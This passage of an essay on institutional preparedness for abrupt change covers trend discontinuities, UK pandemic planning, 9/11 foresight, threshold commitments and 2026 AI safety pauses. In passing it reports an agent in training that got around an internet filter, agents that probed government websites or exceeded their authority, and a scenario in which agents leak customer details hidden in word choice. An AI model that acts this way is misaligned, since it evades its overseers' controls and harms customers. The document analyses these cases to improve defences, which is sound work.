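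Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they seem to have resisted the temptation to be generous fairly well, since they published their spreadsheet and chose a less flattering average than they could have. Other forecasters also expected too much from the programming benchmark. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the best system reached 81%.

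Grading of this kind can show which assumptions in a story are failing and give the writers a reason to revise their dates, but it provides little evidence about the ending. The 2025 part of the story consists mostly of continuing trends, with better agents, more revenue and larger data centres. Somebody who expected AI to make people rich and do no serious harm could have written nearly the same chapter. Events that both sides expected can't show which of them is right about what comes next. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 study had the same difficulty.

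The views differ on the later parts of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems start doing most of the research and, in one of its two endings, turn against people. Accurate predictions for 2025 make the authors somewhat more credible about the speed of progress, but they barely change how likely those later steps are, for the same reason that a good record on benchmarks is little evidence about extinction.

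Accuracy is also a poor measure of a scenario's usefulness. If the company reads the story about the newspaper and stops training its agents on one another's text, the leak doesn't happen and the story scores zero for accuracy. A scenario can also be accurate without leading anyone to change anything. Researchers would have to look at what readers do to find out whether a scenario helps. They could give half of a company's teams a written scenario and the other half a list of the same facts, then count the hazards each team adds to its threat model and the safeguards it changes. Reviewers who don't know which teams read the scenario should judge whether the additions are worth having.

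## How institutions prepare for abrupt change

Few plans start from a scenario. Companies usually predict what their agents will be able to do in three years by extending the trend of the past three. They then hire staff and buy safeguards to match that prediction, so their plans fail if progress suddenly speeds up.

### How often trends jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in the history of technology. The group calls abrupt progress far beyond the trend a discontinuity, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. If a trend grows by *r* a year and then goes from *x₀* to *x₁* within *t* years, the size of the discontinuity is

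$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t$$

In the group's example, a measure had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. It now stands at 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. Some of the data was patchy, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with the past trend. Twelve trends had a clear jump of at least a hundred years. These jumps came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

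Twelve out of 38 is nearly a third, but the researchers picked trends that they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound. Even in these trends, large, clear jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, a planner who extends one trend by ten years has about a 1% chance of meeting such a jump, while one who relies on 30 independent trends over the same period has about a 26% chance of meeting at least one. Extending the line is therefore a sensible way to forecast a single measure, but an institution that depends on many measures should plan for at least one forecast to fail. The rate is rough because the choice of trends raises it and long quiet stretches of early history lower it.

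A jump on one measure may also matter less than it appears. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship still delivered messages of more than about 1,400 words faster. The size of a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

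Planners may learn more from what happens after a jump. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an institution that has just experienced a jump should plan for faster progress from then on.

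People who track the right measure can see some abrupt changes coming. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957. It was fast enough to cross the Atlantic in far less time than any aircraft, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a speed of at least about 7,000 knots to get across. People could have predicted this jump by following rocket development, but not by following only the record for crossing the Atlantic. Similarly, an AI agent that can complete nine of the ten steps in a break-in may cause no harm until it learns the tenth.

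Neither of the two AI trends, chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had a jump of more than ten years' progress. This is only mildly reassuring, because ten years is a long time in AI. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, a jump of one year's progress would multiply it by eight, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it.

### The pandemic that Britain planned for

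The British government had scenarios but planned around the wrong one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), examines how this happened.

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, the government ranked pandemic influenza in its risk assessments as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Officials put the chance at 3% a year because there had been three influenza pandemics in the 20th century. In 2019 they planned for up to 820,000 deaths from influenza, but only 200 from any other new infectious disease.

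The figure of 200 came from experience with SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed case in the UK. The government's expert committee had warned that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak. The health department used SARS as its worst case anyway, which is an example of the Lucretius problem.

Hallett disagrees with the several witnesses who told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a black swan. She argues that SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. In 2018 the World Health Organization had also added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection, to its list of research priorities.

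The government had also rehearsed part of the problem in February 2016, when officials held Exercise Alice, a simulation of a MERS outbreak in England. They asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a plan for more testing, a briefing on South Korea's response, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign each action to someone but never did. It carried out some of the actions at least in part, but didn't finish the briefing or the quarantine planning.

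Eight months later, more than 950 people rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country's plans and capacity couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. At a meeting in February 2017, ministers asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on different kinds of pandemic and on more radical ways to stop transmission. The board that officials set up to do the work left all three out of its plan. It then didn't meet from November 2018 to November 2019.

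People had imagined the virus, at least in outline, but had thought much less about what a country would have to do to stop it. Hallett calls the March 2020 legal order to stay at home "hitherto unimaginable", and no exercise had tested a lockdown, mass testing or mass contact tracing. The risk assessments also covered emergencies one at a time, so they left out the harm that the response itself could do to the economy, and through it to health.

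The planners deserve some sympathy, because in 2019 people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world, and experts across the West agreed that influenza was the greatest danger. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that it didn't have the capacity to plan for many pandemics. Her unit aimed to build capabilities that people could adapt quickly. This is a fair reason not to plan for everything, but the planners needed to add only one scenario, a larger outbreak of a type of virus already on the list.

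South Korea and Taiwan had built up testing and tracing after MERS and SARS, and they found and isolated early cases of Covid-19 quickly. This is good evidence that institutions can learn from past incidents. But the new virus was closely related to the old ones, so we can infer little from their success about how they would have handled a threat that worked differently.

### What American officials had imagined

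The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, finds failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also shows that officials had imagined something very close to the attacks, although people mostly remember the failure of imagination.

In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration described a "suicide hijacking operation". They considered it unlikely because it would give hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

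In 1998 the White House's counterterrorism chief ran a tabletop exercise in which terrorists packed a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

Officials do seem to have underestimated the scale. A week before the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, the same counterterrorism chief asked the national security adviser to picture the day after a strike that killed hundreds of Americans.

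Before the 11 September attacks, the FBI and CIA also had information they didn't use. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorists' interest in flight training. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Senior CIA officials received a briefing on him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the FBI's own acting director didn't hear of the arrest until 11 September.

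American analysts had spent decades developing methods to prevent another Pearl Harbor. They thought through how an enemy might attack, listed the telltale signs, collected intelligence on those signs, and prepared defences. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody had applied these steps to aircraft as weapons. It believes the first step would soon have shown that the terrorists needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, which would have made flight schools an obvious place to look.

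That is plausible, although the Commission already knew how the attack had worked. Elsewhere it is careful about hindsight, and doubts, for example, that putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would have been enough to prevent the attacks.

| | Britain before Covid-19 | United States before 11 September 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently unimagined | A national lockdown enforced by law | Thousands of deaths from hijacked airliners |
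| Imagined but played down | A new coronavirus, with at most 1,000 deaths | A suicide hijacking, as a last resort |
| Known but not followed through | The briefing and quarantine planning from Exercise Alice | The FBI's report on flight training |

In both countries, most of the failures belong in the lower two rows. More scenarios would have done little to help a department that didn't follow through on the ones it had. However, large governments produce so many documents that an inquiry will nearly always find one that described the disaster in advance. Judging how bad it was to ignore that document requires knowing how many similar warnings came to nothing.

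### Plans that mainly reassure

Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary in 2018, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that he had been reassured to learn of the board set up after Exercise Cygnus. Within months of his appointment, the board stopped meeting for a year.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans have no chance of working in a disaster and exist mainly as symbols of control and order. He calls them fantasy documents. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, says that organisations in dangerous industries use such planning to reassure the groups they answer to.

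Clarke got the idea in Valdez, Alaska, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground nearby in 1989. He found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry had its own plans, which he describes in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. In one calculation, 4,000 barrels of oil escape. Skimmers collect 1,000, and crews recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reach the shore, for a total of 62.5%. Clarke would call 20% a success, and he says nobody had ever achieved even that on open water.

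The planners took figures from small spills in sheltered water, where clean-up can work, and applied them to a large spill. Government officials approved the result.

Clarke may be too quick to infer a plan's purpose from the fact that it couldn't work. Its writers may have been short of time or too optimistic, and he acknowledges that the oil companies may believe their own promises. Without knowing why a plan was written, a safety team can still check whether it sets targets that nobody has ever met. If a plan says responders will stop all 40,000 copies of an agent within five minutes, but the best rehearsal took three hours, the company can't rely on the plan.

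Asking to see the plan is also worthwhile. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for it, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, isn't satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

### From signal to decision

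Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new threats. For the search to lead to action, someone has to recognise that a sign matters and tell a person with the power to act. That person has to decide what to do and assign the work, and someone else has to check that it was done.

The United States missed early signs of the September 11 attacks. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, picked up a reference to a man called Nawaf. Its database held enough to identify him as Nawaf al-Hazmi, who became one of the hijackers, but the agency saw its job as answering other agencies' questions, and none asked about him. In March 2000 the CIA received a cable saying that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this on to the FBI.

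In Britain, the failure came at a later stage. Officials had noticed the danger, discussed it with the right people and written down what to do, but nobody was responsible for carrying it out. The handling of OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 failed at another point, when responders recognised what the agents were doing but judged that a response could wait.

These cases suggest that when an organisation fails to act on a warning, someone there has usually noticed it. But the evidence is biased towards this conclusion, because a sign that nobody noticed leaves no document for an inquiry to find.

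Warnings are easy to dismiss because most are false. The White House's counterterrorism chief said the government had received tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of reports of terrorist threats. If a company gets 10,000 alerts a year and five are serious, a good filter might keep four of the five and only 1% of the rest, leaving about 104 alerts. A responder who dismisses them all will be right 25 times out of 26.

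It therefore makes sense to check an alert whenever the harm that ignoring it could cause outweighs the effort of checking, even if the alert is probably false. The company can also give every alert an owner and a deadline, record why somebody closed it, and have an outsider reopen a random sample of closed alerts each month.

The search also has to cover the right places. The first sign of the leak through word choice would probably be a few complaints to customer service, which the security team might never see.

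### Preparing without naming the threat

Some preparation works whatever the threat turns out to be. After SARS in 2003, the British virologist Philip Mortimer warned against quick fixes each time a new disease appeared. He wanted laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, which help even against a previously unknown virus.

Hallett recommends something similar for research. Scientists can design a study in advance, leaving the name of the disease blank, and start it as soon as an outbreak begins. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine such studies.

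An AI company could keep a current list of everything its agents can reach, train enough people to read agents' logs, and maintain contacts at other companies. It could also practise running its business for a day with the agents switched off.

General capabilities are limited by the cases their designers had in mind. Hammond's unit wanted capabilities that people could adapt, but planners focused on influenza and assumed the disease would spread, so they gave little attention to mass testing and tracing. A company that chooses its "general" safeguards while thinking about hidden instructions may end up with safeguards that do little more than filter mail. It can check for this by testing them on a scenario it did not use to choose them.

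In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their policy advice on resilience, by which they mean taking steps before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would create single points of failure.

Their approach suits unfamiliar risks because a separate backup works the same way whether an attacker, a bug or a confused agent wiped the original. But it assumes people will still be able to respond after the harm begins. Anyone who takes Christiano's fears of an AI takeover seriously will want protection that works earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor give such scenarios much less weight, so the disagreement is largely about how likely an unrecoverable disaster is, which the forecasts don't settle.

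A threshold commitment is an organisation's promise to take a stated action if it observes a stated capability or event. For example, a company might promise to stop all test runs within an hour if any agent reaches a computer outside the test. People then don't have to argue during a crisis about the downsides of stopping. The commitment also works for causes that nobody foresaw, as long as the threshold specifies what happens rather than how. The threshold "an agent reaches an outside computer" covers routes that no engineer has thought of, which "an agent exploits the flaw in the shared service" would miss.

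An organisation that has promised to stop can usually change its promise, and it will be most tempted to do so when it has the most to lose by stopping.

Someone must also have the authority to stop work when no threshold applies. Suppose a day's halt costs a company $200,000 and a serious break-in would cost $20 million. If halting would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1%. An engineer who expects blame for an unnecessary halt will want to be much surer than that. Clarke reports that people on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig objected to the risky procedure that led to the blowout, and a BP official overruled them. A company can reduce the pressure to keep working by letting the on-call engineer stop work alone, requiring two senior people to restart it, and publicly thanking staff for halts that turn out to be unnecessary.

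### A narrow defence or a broad one

General preparation costs money that could be spent on the threat everyone expects. Suppose the invented company must choose between two defences. The narrow one uses filters against hidden instructions. The broad one limits what every agent can reach, which slows the agents down. The table gives the total loss, including the cost of the defence, in millions of dollars.

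| | Expected threat comes | Unfamiliar threat comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow defence | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Broad defence | 25 | 40 | 15 |

Regret is how much more the company loses than it would have lost with the better defence against the threat that came. If the unfamiliar threat comes, a company with the narrow defence loses 100 instead of 40, so its regret is 60. If the expected threat comes, a company with the broad defence loses 25 instead of 10, so its regret is 15. A company that wants to minimise its largest possible regret picks the broad defence.

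A company that wants the lowest expected loss needs a probability. If *p* is the chance that the threat is the unfamiliar one, the broad defence is better when

$$25(1-p) + 40p < 10(1-p) + 100p$$

which simplifies to *p* > 0.2. The broad defence therefore has the lower expected loss only if the unfamiliar threat is more than 20% likely. At 10%, the narrow defence loses 19 on average and the broad one 26.5.

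In a choice between two options and two threats, the regret rule always gives the same answer as treating the threats as equally likely, even though it uses no explicit probabilities. A manager who is confident that unfamiliar threats are rare has good reason to reject it. The 20% threshold also depends heavily on the narrow defence's estimated loss of 100, which is a guess about an event that nobody has described. If that loss were 325, the broad defence would be worth buying whenever the probability of an unfamiliar threat was above 5%.

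Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's risk assessments in 2021, advised that likelihood shouldn't be the main guide to priorities because it is often hard to estimate, and Hallett agrees. This advice is sensible for very large and poorly understood threats, but a government that ignored likelihood altogether would have no way to choose among imaginable disasters.

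Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for choices like this. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in a very large number of possible futures. They find the conditions in which it does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. People who disagree about how likely each future is can still do this together, because they only need to agree on how the plan would perform in each one.

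In the example, the company would use the method to look for a third option. Suppose it keeps the narrow defence and gives its on-call engineers the authority and tools to stop every agent at once. The loss is 12 if the expected threat comes and 60 if the unfamiliar one does. This option has the lowest expected loss of the three when the unfamiliar threat is between about 5% and 39% likely. Managers who put the chance at 10% and 30% would have disagreed about the first two options, but they can agree on this one. The broad defence still has the smallest maximum regret, at 15 compared with 20, so the company would have to decide whether that matters more than the third option's lower expected loss.

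The method can't include a future that its model can't produce. A model of attacks through email and published code would never generate the leak through word choice, no matter how many times the analysts ran it.

### What changed in 2026

Several months before the summer's break-ins, Anthropic changed its main threshold commitment, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) cover the new version, which took effect on 24 February. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

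One argument for this is that a company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. But the pledge no longer gives any protection when competing companies are nearly level, which is probably when people will be most tempted to skimp on safety.

OpenAI came closer to using a threshold as intended. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its safety framework's "critical" level for hacking. Without waiting for certainty, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Four weeks later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

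Other pauses followed incidents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. In September, an agent in training got around an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

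Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause came about six months after it weakened its pledge, so companies may pause without having promised to. A promise could get them to pause before the damage, when there is less public pressure.

Pausing an agent keeps it from causing new harm by any route, but the triggers for a pause covered far fewer risks. They mostly concerned hacking or agents getting out of their test environments, which everyone was watching for by August. No comparable trigger would have made a company pause over customer details hidden in ordinary summaries.

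OpenAI also shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authority (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Such a test is fairly general because it can catch an agent that breaks out by a new method. It would still miss the leak through word choice, since the agents have permission to write summaries.

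Governments have taken fewer binding measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, as the Associated Press's headline suggests, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). New York's RAISE Act is legally binding and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register from November 2026, so officials will at least know whom to contact in any kind of incident.

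Outside auditors who only confirm that a company has a response plan and a safety committee will provide the kind of reassurance that Hancock got from his board. An auditor who arrives unannounced, asks staff to stop every AI agent and times how long they take would learn something that applies to almost any incident, including an unfamiliar one.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help with threats neither government has imagined, if officials practise using it. In 1998, Pentagon officials had fighters ready but no agreed way to ask the president for permission to use them.

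The table sets these changes against the July break-in and the leak through word choice. The answers are judgements, since nobody has tested them.

| Change | Would it have helped in July? | Would it help with the leak through word choice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of agents' reasoning | Probably | Only if the agents write about what they are doing |
| Pausing work with the most capable models | Yes, if it had come early enough | Only once somebody notices the leak |
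| Testing whether a model stays within its authority | Probably | No |
| Outside auditors | Perhaps | Perhaps, if they can look beyond the company's own list |

None of these changes commits a company to act on harm it can't explain. A company could promise, for example, to stop publishing its agents' text if customer details turn up outside the company and nobody has found the cause within 48 hours. The cause will usually be something ordinary, such as a stolen laptop, and the company could resume publishing as soon as it found that cause. In the rare case where the agents' text was leaking the details, the pause would already have stopped the leak.
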